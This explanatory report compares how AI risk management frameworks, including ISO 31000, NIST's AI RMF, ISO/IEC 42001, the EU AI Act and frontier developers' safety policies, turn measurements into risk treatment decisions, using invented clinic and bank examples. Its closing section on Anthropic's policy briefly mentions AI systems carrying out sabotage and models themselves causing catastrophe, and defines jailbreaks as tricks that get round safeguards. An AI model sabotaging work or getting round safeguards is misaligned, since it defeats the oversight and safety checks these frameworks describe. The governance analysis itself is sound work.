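# Measurement in AI risk management frameworks and how it bears on risk treatment

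## What does it mean to measure and to treat an AI risk?

AI risk management means working out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, and then deciding what to do about it. Several bodies publish frameworks for it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issues ISO 31000, a general guide for any organisation and type of risk, along with standards specific to AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have written their own safety frameworks, and the European Union has put risk management duties into law.

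Under each of these, an organisation measures something about its system, records the result and uses it to decide, for example, whether to release the system, restrict it or stop. Whether the result can support that decision depends on what the organisation measured and on whether everyone means the same thing by the main terms. People often use these terms differently.

### Risk

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product-safety standards. It also cites an older formulation by Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences. The scenario matters because likelihood can only be estimated for a specified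 event. To estimate the risk of a chatbot, for example, an assessor must first say what the chatbot would do wrong.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the text of ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. On that definition, a delayed launch is a risk to a developer, while harm to a stranger counts only if it affects an objective, such as a safety goal or a legal duty. Touzet and colleagues think this makes ISO 31000 less relevant to advanced AI, because it concerns risk to the organisation, while the harms from AI reach society at large. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework, falls in between. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which may also be positive or negative.

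Some frontier developers use a narrower concept of risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of five companies with international standards and found that most left their definition of risk implicit. OpenAI referred explicitly to "marginal risk", the risk a model poses compared with a baseline. If the baseline includes what rival models can already do, a model's marginal risk falls whenever a rival releases something equally dangerous, even though the model itself has not changed.

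For AI, the safety-engineering sense is the most useful of these because people outside the organisation bear so much of the harm. It doesn't specify how to combine likelihood with severity. Multiplying them gives an expected harm, which is convenient, but the result is the same for a thousand small mishaps as for one disaster a thousand times worse. An organisation that cares more about the disaster has to state that preference separately.

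### The ISO 31000 cycle

ISO (2018) describes risk management as a cycle of identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them against criteria, treating them, and monitoring the outcome. ISO has listed this edition for revision since October 2024. Each step uses measurement for a different purpose. Suppose a dental clinic lets an AI assistant answer patients' emails and gives it access to their records. One risk is that the assistant sends a patient's details to somebody else. The figures below are invented.

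Before assessing anything, the clinic needs risk criteria, which it will use to judge whether a risk matters. ISO asks organisations to specify how much and what type of risk they may take, and to decide how they will measure likelihood and consequences. Ziosi and colleagues cite a strict criterion from aviation of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The clinic decides to tolerate at most two disclosures a year. ISO sensibly expects organisations to review their criteria and amend them if necessary, but a limit no longer constrains anyone if it is changed after the results are in.

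The next step is identification, which mostly means listing risks. Staff consider causes and events, review past incidents and watch for indicators of emerging risks. There is little to measure yet, but the list determines what is measured later. Frontier developers depart from ISO's procedure at this step. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the developers' frameworks typically start from a fixed set of catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describe no process for finding others.

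In the analysis step, the clinic estimates the size of the risk. In a trial of 5,000 emails, the assistant discloses a record once. The clinic sends 50,000 emails a year, so it expects ten disclosures annually. ISO also wants the analysis to cover existing controls (measures that already limit the risk) and how much confidence to place in the figures. Here the clinic can have very little confidence, because one event in 5,000 trials is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with anything from fewer than one disclosure a year to more than fifty. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends using a combination of techniques.

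The clinic then compares its estimate of ten with its criterion of two. ISO calls this comparison "risk evaluation", which causes confusion because AI developers use "evaluation" for a structured test of a model. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, such a test belongs to the analysis step. It only supplies a number for the comparison. The comparison need not lead to treatment, since ISO's list of possible decisions also includes doing nothing further, keeping existing controls, reconsidering the objectives and analysing the risk further. Because the clinic's estimate is so rough, a longer trial would be a reasonable first move.

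Suppose the longer trial confirms the figure of ten, and the clinic treats the risk by holding every email that contains patient data until a member of staff approves it. ISO describes treatment as a loop: choose an option, carry it out, assess whether it works, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat if it isn't. So the clinic also has to measure how many wrongful disclosures staff catch. If they catch nine in ten, one a year gets through, which is within the clinic's limit. If they catch seven in ten, three get through and the clinic needs another treatment. ISO warns that treatments may not produce the expected outcome and can introduce new risks. For example, staff who approve hundreds of emails a day may stop reading them.

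Monitoring covers what happens afterwards. If the vendor updates the model and the assistant starts disclosing a record once in 1,000 emails, the staff may still catch nine in ten, but five disclosures a year will get through, more than twice the limit. Because nothing at the clinic has changed, only continued measurement would reveal the problem.

### Four kinds of treatment

There are four basic things to do about an assessed risk: reduce it, avoid it, share it or accept it.

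Most people think of treating a risk as reducing it. The approval step at the clinic makes a disclosure less likely. Giving the assistant access only to appointment times would make a disclosure less serious, since a misdirected email could then reveal only when a patient had an appointment.

Avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that causes it. The clinic could decide not to use AI for email. NIST reserves a strong version of this for unacceptable risks, for instance when severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. In these cases, it says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently.

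Sharing, or transferring, a risk means that another party bears part of the loss. The clinic might buy insurance, or sign a contract under which the vendor pays for some of the damage. This option suits AI risks less well than fire risks, because it changes who pays but leaves the patient whose records were mishandled no better off. For harms to the public, a transfer may leave the risk, in the safety sense, unchanged.

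An organisation accepts a risk when it knowingly carries on despite the risk. For example, a clinic may judge it tolerable that its AI assistant sometimes gives patients the wrong opening hours, and record that decision.

ISO's own list has seven entries. Three are forms of reduction: removing the source of the risk, changing its likelihood and changing its consequences. Another, taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity, fits none of the four and makes sense only if risk includes possible gains.

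### Tolerance, residual risk and the rival vocabularies

Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation has said it will accept, and residual risk is what remains after treatment. The clinic's tolerance is two disclosures a year, and its residual risk after the approval step is one. Most decisions in a risk management framework depend on how these two quantities compare.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), an unaltered adoption of ISO's vocabulary standard, defines risk tolerance as readiness to bear the residual risk to achieve one's objectives. NIST's definition is nearly the same but omits the word "residual". NIST leaves the level of tolerance to organisations, within applicable law and sector rules. It acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has resolved how to specify a tolerance. This is a considerable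 limitation for severe AI risks, where agreement on a tolerable level is hardest to reach.

ISO and NIST differ more clearly on treatment. For ISO, treatment is any process to modify risk, which covers all the options above, including a decision to retain the risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In its description of Manage, treatment consists of plans to respond to, recover from and communicate about incidents, and the four options are listed under "risk response". Elsewhere in the same function, though, NIST uses "treatment" in a sense closer to ISO's. A company that reports a "treatment plan" might therefore mean that it has decided to withdraw a product, or that it has a plan for responding if the product fails.

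ISO counts retaining a risk by informed decision as treatment, yet the ISO vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted also allows acceptance to "occur without risk treatment". A clinic that finds a risk within its criteria and does nothing has accepted the risk without treating it, but if it weighs the options before deciding to do nothing, it has treated the risk. The effect on patients is the same in both cases, so only the clinic's written reasons distinguish them.

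NIST defines residual risk in two ways, and the choice can change a reported result. It uses ISO's definition in *Framing Risk*, but under Manage it defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. If one disclosure a year still gets through at the clinic and 200 emails a year give the wrong opening hours, both count as residual risk under ISO's definition, which ISO notes can also include risks nobody has identified. On a literal reading of the Manage definition, only the emails count, because the clinic mitigated the disclosures. A more generous reading takes "unmitigated" to mean the unmitigated part of each risk, so the remaining disclosure counts too. Even then, adding the risks requires a common unit, and it is hard to say how many emails with the wrong opening hours equal one leaked medical record. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and may resolve this.

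Frontier developers mostly use neither vocabulary. Ziosi and colleagues found that they say "mitigations" or "safeguards" where ISO says treatment, and that capability thresholds serve as their risk criteria. Accepting a risk isn't naturally called "mitigation", so developers can easily accept one without naming the decision.

### What there is to measure

An organisation that sets out to measure an AI risk can measure four different things.

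Capability is what a model can do when it is made to try. To measure it in the clinic's assistant, a tester would order the assistant to retrieve confidential records and give it every help. Propensity is what a model tends to do when left to act. To measure this, the tester would give the assistant ordinary tasks and count how often it includes a record nobody asked for. The strength of a safeguard is how reliably it works, ideally when tested against someone trying to defeat it. Harm in the world is what happens to patients. An organisation learns about it from complaints and incident reports, which arrive late and are rarely complete.

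For a single route to harm, these fit together roughly as follows:

expected harm per year = number of tasks × propensity × capability × share that gets past the safeguard × damage per case

Here propensity is the share of tasks in which the model attempts the harmful act, and capability is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For the clinic, this gives 50,000 × 1/5,000 × 1 × 1/10, or one disclosure a year, multiplied by the damage each disclosure does. The capability term is 1 because any assistant that can send email is able to send the wrong one.

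A very low capability limits the risk whatever the other terms are, provided the testers elicited everything the model could do. A high capability is much weaker evidence of the size of the risk, since propensity and safeguards may still keep the expected harm small. When people misuse a model deliberately, their intentions largely replace the model's propensity. The terms also depend on one another. For example, a model good enough to find well-hidden records may also be good enough to word an email so that a tired member of staff approves it. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts at quantification tend to overlook such dependencies.

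They also found that public estimates of AI risk were largely limited to the capability term. In their view, capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues similarly found that the developers' frameworks left unclear how test results translate into an assessment of risk.

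Even the capability term is usually measured by proxy. Testers infer a capability from a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and Touzet and colleagues note that such a score probably reflects several capabilities at once. Most measurements in AI risk management are also proxies, and a decision-maker may need several inferences to get from the measurement to the harm in question. NIST warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed, and that laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in use. It adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

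Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users take it to measure. NIST asks organisations to consider it but does not define it. A multiple-choice exam on privacy law would have poor construct validity as a test of whether the clinic's assistant protects patients' records, because the assistant could answer every question correctly and still attach the wrong file.

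## What do the general frameworks ask organisations to measure?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers what to measure in its Measure function and what to do with the results in its Manage function. Measure consists of 22 statements, called subcategories, of what an organisation should have in place. NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories and work through the functions in any order.

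To see what this involves, take an imaginary bank that wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about loans.

### The Measure function

Measure 1 is about choosing metrics. Under Measure 1.1, the bank starts with the most significant risks it has identified, picks a metric for each, and documents any risk it will not or cannot measure. The most significant risk might be wrong advice, such as telling a customer that she can repay a loan early for free when her contract includes a fee. The metric could be the share of answers that are wrong, or the average amount a wrong answer costs a customer. One version of the assistant might do better than another on the first metric but worse on the second.

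NIST does not say which metrics to use. *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggestions that accompanies the framework, recommends that organisations write down their criteria for selecting metrics and list the metrics they considered but did not use. This is good advice, because an organisation that tries six metrics and reports only one can usually find a flattering one.

Measure 1.2 calls for regular checks that the metrics are still appropriate and that existing controls work. Measure 1.3 calls for the involvement of people who did not build the system. They can be internal experts, independent assessors or both, so the bank can satisfy Measure 1.3 entirely with its own staff.

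Measure 2 contains thirteen subcategories about testing. Five of them concern the quality of the tests:

- The organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools (2.1).
- Tests that involve people protect them and represent the relevant population (2.2).
- Tests take place in conditions similar to those of deployment (2.3).
- The organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise (2.5).
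- The organisation evaluates whether its metrics and testing processes were effective (2.13).

Another seven cover safety (2.6), security and resilience (2.7), transparency and accountability (2.8), explanation of the model and its output (2.9), privacy (2.10), fairness (2.11) and environmental impact (2.12). The remaining one, 2.4, calls for monitoring the system's behaviour in production.

The standard of proof varies a lot between the subcategories. Measure 2.10 only requires the organisation to examine and document privacy risk, whereas Measure 2.6 requires it to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely. Measure 2.6 is the only subcategory in the function that requires the organisation to compare a result with the tolerance. If the bank found that its assistant leaked personal data in one conversation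 out of ten and documented this, it would satisfy Measure 2.10, but it would still have to deal with the leak under Manage and under privacy law.

The Playbook also warns that averages can hide failures. An assistant that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly may still get half of the questions about missed payments wrong, if few customers ask them. NIST recommends looking for such pockets of failure, especially where they could do serious harm, and breaking results down by characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region.

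Under Measure 3, the organisation tracks known and emerging risks over time by comparing the system's actual performance in use with its intended performance (3.1), and considers how to track risks that have no metric yet (3.2). It also gives users a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and includes their reports in its metrics (3.3). The bank should therefore add a complaint about an unexpected repayment fee to the assistant's error count, as well as sending it to the complaints department.

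Measure 4 concerns the measurements themselves. Domain experts and users help connect them to the setting where the system is used (4.1) and check whether the results show that it performs consistently as intended (4.2). For example, a loan adviser might notice that the test questions are all neatly phrased, while real customers often leave out relevant facts. The organisation also uses consultations and field data to identify measurable improvements or declines in performance (4.3). The 2023 framework gives little detail on benchmarks or monitoring, but NIST has since written about each separately.

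### How Manage uses the results

NIST says that measurement results feed into Manage, without specifying which result belongs to which decision. Judging by what each decision requires, the main connections are these:

| Manage outcome | Decision | Measurements that bear on it | What NIST leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Whether to go ahead with development or deployment | Performance in realistic conditions (2.3), validity (2.5), safety against the tolerance (2.6) | Which result means "no" |
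| 1.2 | Which risks to treat first | Test results from Measure 2, with estimates of likelihood and impact from Map | How to weigh likelihood, impact and cost |
| 1.3 | Whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk | Test results and the effectiveness of existing controls (1.2) | Which response suits which result |
| 1.4 | What residual risk to document for buyers and users | A retest after treatment, compared with the tolerance (2.6) | The unit, and how to add up different risks |
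| 2.4 | When to override or switch off the system | Behaviour in production (2.4) | The trigger and the person responsible |
| 4.1 | How to monitor the system after deployment | Tracking (3.1) and users' reports (3.3) | How often to look, and what counts as an alarm |

NIST expects an organisation to make the go or no-go decision twice. The first decision comes after the Map function, in which the organisation works out the purpose and context of its system, and before any testing. The bank might decide at that point that loan advice is a bad use for an AI assistant. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation decides again once it has results.

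Priority under Manage 1.2 depends on the available resources and methods as well as on impact and likelihood. This is realistic, but it means a small risk with an easy fix can come before a large one that nobody knows how to treat. Under Manage 2.1, organisations should also consider viable alternatives that do not use AI, a comparison that is easy to forget. An error rate of 3 per cent for the bank's assistant looks better if its human advisers give wrong advice in 4 per cent of cases.

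### What NIST leaves open

As the last column of the table suggests, NIST prescribes no metric, threshold or tolerance. Map 1.5 only calls for the organisation to determine and document its own tolerances, and the Playbook suggests defining acceptable limits for performance, with corrections for when the system exceeds them. Two banks that tolerate error rates of 1 and 5 per cent could therefore get the same test results for the same assistant and reach opposite decisions while both following the framework.

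NIST's framework doesn't set an acceptable error rate because it covers both film recommendations and medical diagnosis, and no single rate would make sense for both. An outsider who hears that a company follows the framework therefore learns very little about how safe the company's products are.

The more serious gap is that NIST lets organisations carry out the framework's functions in any order, so a company can test its system first and then document a risk tolerance that the system already meets. Most users would start with Map, where the tolerance belongs.

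A new version could change this. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page described version 1.0 as "being revised", and the July copy of the framework's core text carried a notice that a revision was in progress. No revised version appears to have come out by late November 2026, so the 2023 text is still current. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it revises the framework. In April, it published a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which would adapt the framework to that field.

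### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published two relevant standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. Organisations can be certified against this standard, but not against NIST's framework.

The standard requires a risk assessment process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when the organisation repeats it. For example, if loan specialists grade the assistant's answers in the bank's first test and another AI model grades them in the second, a fall in the error rate may only mean that the second grader was more lenient. The assessment must consider consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, estimate likelihood where applicable, and compare the resulting level of risk with the organisation's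 criteria.

To treat risks, the organisation selects treatment options and the controls needed to carry them out. It then compares these controls with the 38 reference controls in an annex to make sure it has not overlooked a necessary one. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each control. Management must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

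A separate impact assessment covers how the system could affect individuals, groups and societies, in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. Its results feed into the risk assessment. This partly addresses the criticism by Touzet and colleagues that ISO 31000 concentrates on risks to the organisation.

Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to determine what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, when to do it and when to analyse the results, and to keep evidence of the results. The clause doesn't prescribe any particular measurement. The bank's certificate would therefore show that the bank has a process for choosing and using measurements, but a customer could not infer from it how often the assistant is wrong.

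ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on AI risk management and contains no requirements. It follows ISO 31000 step by step and adds material about AI, including lists of objectives and sources of risk, and a mapping of risk management onto the life cycle of an AI system. It is most useful for identifying risks. For example, it lists poor training data and excessive automation as sources of risk, which a bank might otherwise overlook, but it doesn't set a limit for either.

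### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk, which it defines in the safety-engineering sense. The bank's assistant would probably count as high-risk if the bank used it to assess whether individual customers are creditworthy, but answering questions about loans would not be enough to make it high-risk.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and adopt measures against them. It also gives an order of preference for treating them. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and gives deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The provider must judge both the remaining risk from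 each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable.

Article 9 sets stricter testing requirements than NIST or ISO. The provider must test the system before placing it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A provider who picks a threshold after seeing the results has therefore not complied, whereas NIST leaves open when thresholds are set.

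However, the Act does not set the thresholds or define what makes a threshold probabilistic. A provider could read the phrase as a limit on a probability, such as "at most 1 per cent of answers are wrong", or as a required degree of confidence, such as "we are 95 per cent sure that at most 1 per cent of answers are wrong". The second is much harder to meet, as the bank example below shows.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring or recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

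### Profiles for types of model and for sectors

Because the general frameworks leave so much open, other bodies have written more specific versions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman, maintain a profile that adapts NIST's framework to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers cannot test every use of such a model, so the profile puts more weight on dangerous capabilities and foreseeable misuse. It recommends adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, thresholds for unacceptable risk, and a check of the high-priority steps at each major go or no-go decision. The profile is much more specific than NIST's framework about which risks to examine, but developers still have considerable freedom in deciding what level of risk is unacceptable.

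The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework of February 2026 adapts NIST's framework for financial firms and is more detailed. It contains 230 control objectives, which are statements of what a firm's controls should achieve. How many apply to a firm depends on how far it has adopted AI. The objectives give the bank a much better checklist, but they do not set an acceptable error rate, so the bank still has to choose one.

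US banking regulators have also published guidance since 2011 on "model risk", the risk of relying on quantitative models that may be wrong or misused. The current version is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other banking regulators on 17 April 2026. It replaces the 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which NIST's Playbook still cites.

The guidance describes three components of validation. Reviewers examine whether a model's design and assumptions are sound, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor whether it keeps performing as conditions change. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism of the model by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. This goes further than NIST's Measure 1.3, which does not require assessors to have that influence.

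The Federal Reserve says that adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model may be warranted when its errors exceed the bank's "established performance thresholds", which the bank sets itself. This guidance is not enforceable and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. This is a larger problem for the imaginary bank, because the guidance covers its credit-scoring model but not an assistant that writes answers to customers. For the excluded systems, the regulators say only that the bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls.

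One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since addressed the excluded systems. On 4 November 2026, it issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and other non-statutory documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that the White House wanted a name that conveys what they can do. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, but the OCC is not writing about such systems. Agencies do not have to revise older documents, so NIST's framework keeps its name.

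The OCC's framework (2026) suggests that banks base the strength of their controls more on the consequences of failure than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework describes four illustrative risk tiers, but Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC attaches no mandatory scoring formula or fixed controls to them. Banks also don't need to define a separate risk appetite for AI.

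Two of the OCC's points about measurement go beyond the April guidance. The first, which the law firm Steptoe highlights in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), is that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary from one run to the next or if a vendor can change it. The second, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), is that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Both points apply to the bank's assistant, but the OCC creates no new requirements and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

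### An entry in a risk register

So the bank has to set its own limit. It decides, before testing, to tolerate wrong advice in at most 1 per cent of answers. It then records the risk in a risk register, which is a list of an organisation's risks with their assessments and treatments:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant gives a customer wrong advice about a loan, and the customer loses money |
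| Metric | Share of answers that loan specialists judge to be wrong |
| Tolerance | 1 per cent |
| First test | 15 wrong in 500, or 3 per cent (95 per cent interval: 1.8 to 4.9 per cent) |
| Treatment | A member of staff reviews every answer before the customer receives it |
| Retest | 4 wrong in 500, or 0.8 per cent (95 per cent interval: 0.3 to 2.0 per cent) |
| Residual risk | To be completed |
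| Decision | To be completed |

The interval is roughly the range of true error rates compatible with the test result. After the first test, the whole range is above 1 per cent, so the bank can be confident that the assistant exceeds the tolerance. The bank adds human review, and the retest gives an error rate of 0.8 per cent, which is below the tolerance. But its interval extends to 2 per cent, twice the tolerance.

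Whether the bank has met its tolerance depends on the burden of proof. The assistant passes if the bank may release it unless the evidence shows that it is too risky, but fails if the bank must first show that it is safe enough. NIST's wording favours the stricter reading, because in Measure 2.6 it asks organisations to demonstrate that the residual risk does not exceed the tolerance. Four errors in 500 do not demonstrate that, since an assistant with a true error rate of 1.5 per cent would make four or fewer errors in about 13 per cent of such tests.

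The bank's retest had little chance of succeeding. With 500 cases, even one wrong answer gives an interval that reaches 1.1 per cent, so only a perfect score would have put the whole interval below the tolerance. The bank should have worked this out before the test. To apply a tolerance of 1 per cent, it also has to decide how sure it needs to be of meeting it, and that decision determines how many cases it has to test.

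The bank should enter the residual risk in the register as "0.8 per cent, interval 0.3 to 2.0; not shown to be within tolerance", and should not shorten this to "within tolerance". Registers often feed into summaries for senior management. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends this practice for technology risks in general. If the register omits the uncertainty, the executives who accept the risk will not see it.

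The bank should also read the four wrong answers, because the metric counts a slightly wrong processing time and a seriously wrong repayment fee as one error each. Reviewers will probably miss the plausible errors, and these could well be the most expensive.

The bank could then run a larger test, but if the error rate stayed at 0.8 per cent, it would need about 9,500 cases to bring the top of the interval down to 1 per cent, and a member of staff would have to review each one. It should fix the number of cases in advance, because retesting until the result is good will eventually produce a good result by chance.

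Improving the treatment may take less work. If better review brought the error rate down to 0.2 per cent, about 600 cases would be enough. The bank could, for instance, have the assistant quote the relevant clause of the contract so that the reviewer can check the answer against it.

Alternatively, the bank could release the assistant only for questions where a wrong answer would do little harm, such as which documents to bring to an appointment, and send the rest to human advisers. This avoids part of the risk and produces data from real customers. Specialists would need to audit a sample of the answers customers received, because the bank cannot tell from the errors reviewers catch how many they miss.

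A limited release also needs a trigger for switching the assistant off, as in Manage 2.4, and where the bank sets it depends on the burden of proof. If the bank waited until the whole interval was above 1 per cent, it would not act until an audit of 1,000 answers found 17 wrong. A bank that wants to protect its customers would set the trigger lower.

Finally, management could accept the uncertainty and release the assistant for all loan questions. This may be defensible if the human advisers make more mistakes than the assistant, but management should record in the register that it accepted a risk that may be up to twice the tolerance, why it did so, and who approved it. On the evidence so far, the limited release with a better review process is more sensible.

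## How do frontier AI developers get from test results to safeguards?

The imaginary bank had to choose its own limit because the general frameworks do not supply one. Frontier developers also choose their own limits, but they publish them in advance. These limits, called capability thresholds, concern what a model can do. When a model reaches one, the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

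Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### The if-then design

Under frontier AI developers' safety policies, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as help criminals attack a city's water supply, the developer must have certain safeguards in place.

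The developer begins with a threat scenario, which specifies who does the harm, how they do it and what stops them now. For example, a gang wants to extort money from a water company. It can already steal an employee's password, but it lacks the skill to get from the office computers into the systems that control the pumps.

The threshold describes a model that would give the gang what it lacks. The developer might define the threshold as the ability to carry out an entire intrusion into a well-defended industrial network with only general instructions from a person.

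Developers then run evaluations, usually starting with cheap automated tests and moving to expensive ones only if the model does well. If the model cannot navigate a simple practice network, the developer can rule the capability out, provided the testers tried seriously to elicit it, for example by giving the model good tools and many attempts. Success is harder to interpret because nobody is defending a practice network. A model can do too well for the developer to rule the capability out, even though nobody has shown that it could attack a real water company. Such ambiguous results cause much of the difficulty in applying these policies.

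The developer also needs a safety margin, because a model may be more capable than its test results suggest and may improve after the test. Suppose a full attack has ten stages. The developer thinks its testers may have missed one stage that the model can complete, and expects better tools and further training to add up to two more before the next test. The developer should then act once a model completes seven stages in testing, because the model could be able to complete all ten before the next test.

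The last step is to put the safeguards in place. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and monitoring, make the released model harder to misuse. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. If adequate safeguards are not ready, the strict version of the design requires the developer to hold back the release or stop training.

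Deciding all this beforehand helps because the developer commits itself before it has a finished model and a launch date to defend. The developer still has to use judgement at every step, and the three leading companies leave room for it in different places.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed this design closely. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next capability level. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model if it was sufficiently far from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

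Anthropic dropped the fixed safety margin from its policy first. In 2023, it required a buffer of six times the "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts both computing power and better algorithms. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. In October 2024, it replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities.

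Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The current version, 3.4 (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't.

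| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it thinks a frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls, security and searches for jailbreaks (tricks that get round safeguards) | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
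| A model can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and share the most worrying threats with policymakers | The same for well-resourced attackers |
| AI systems with wide access could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and the level of risk | The systems will not carry out such sabotage |
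| AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and check all critical development work, and invest in security research and alignment assessments | State-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

For each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. This leaves a lot of room for judgement, because Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It says AI is developing too fast for that, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that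 rival models already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and that the new policy's fundamental principle is flexibility. Holden Karnofsky defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky is right about the policy's text, but he also acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

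Anthropic still commits to delaying in two cases. The first is if it has developed or is about to develop a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. In other cases, Anthropic can still pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

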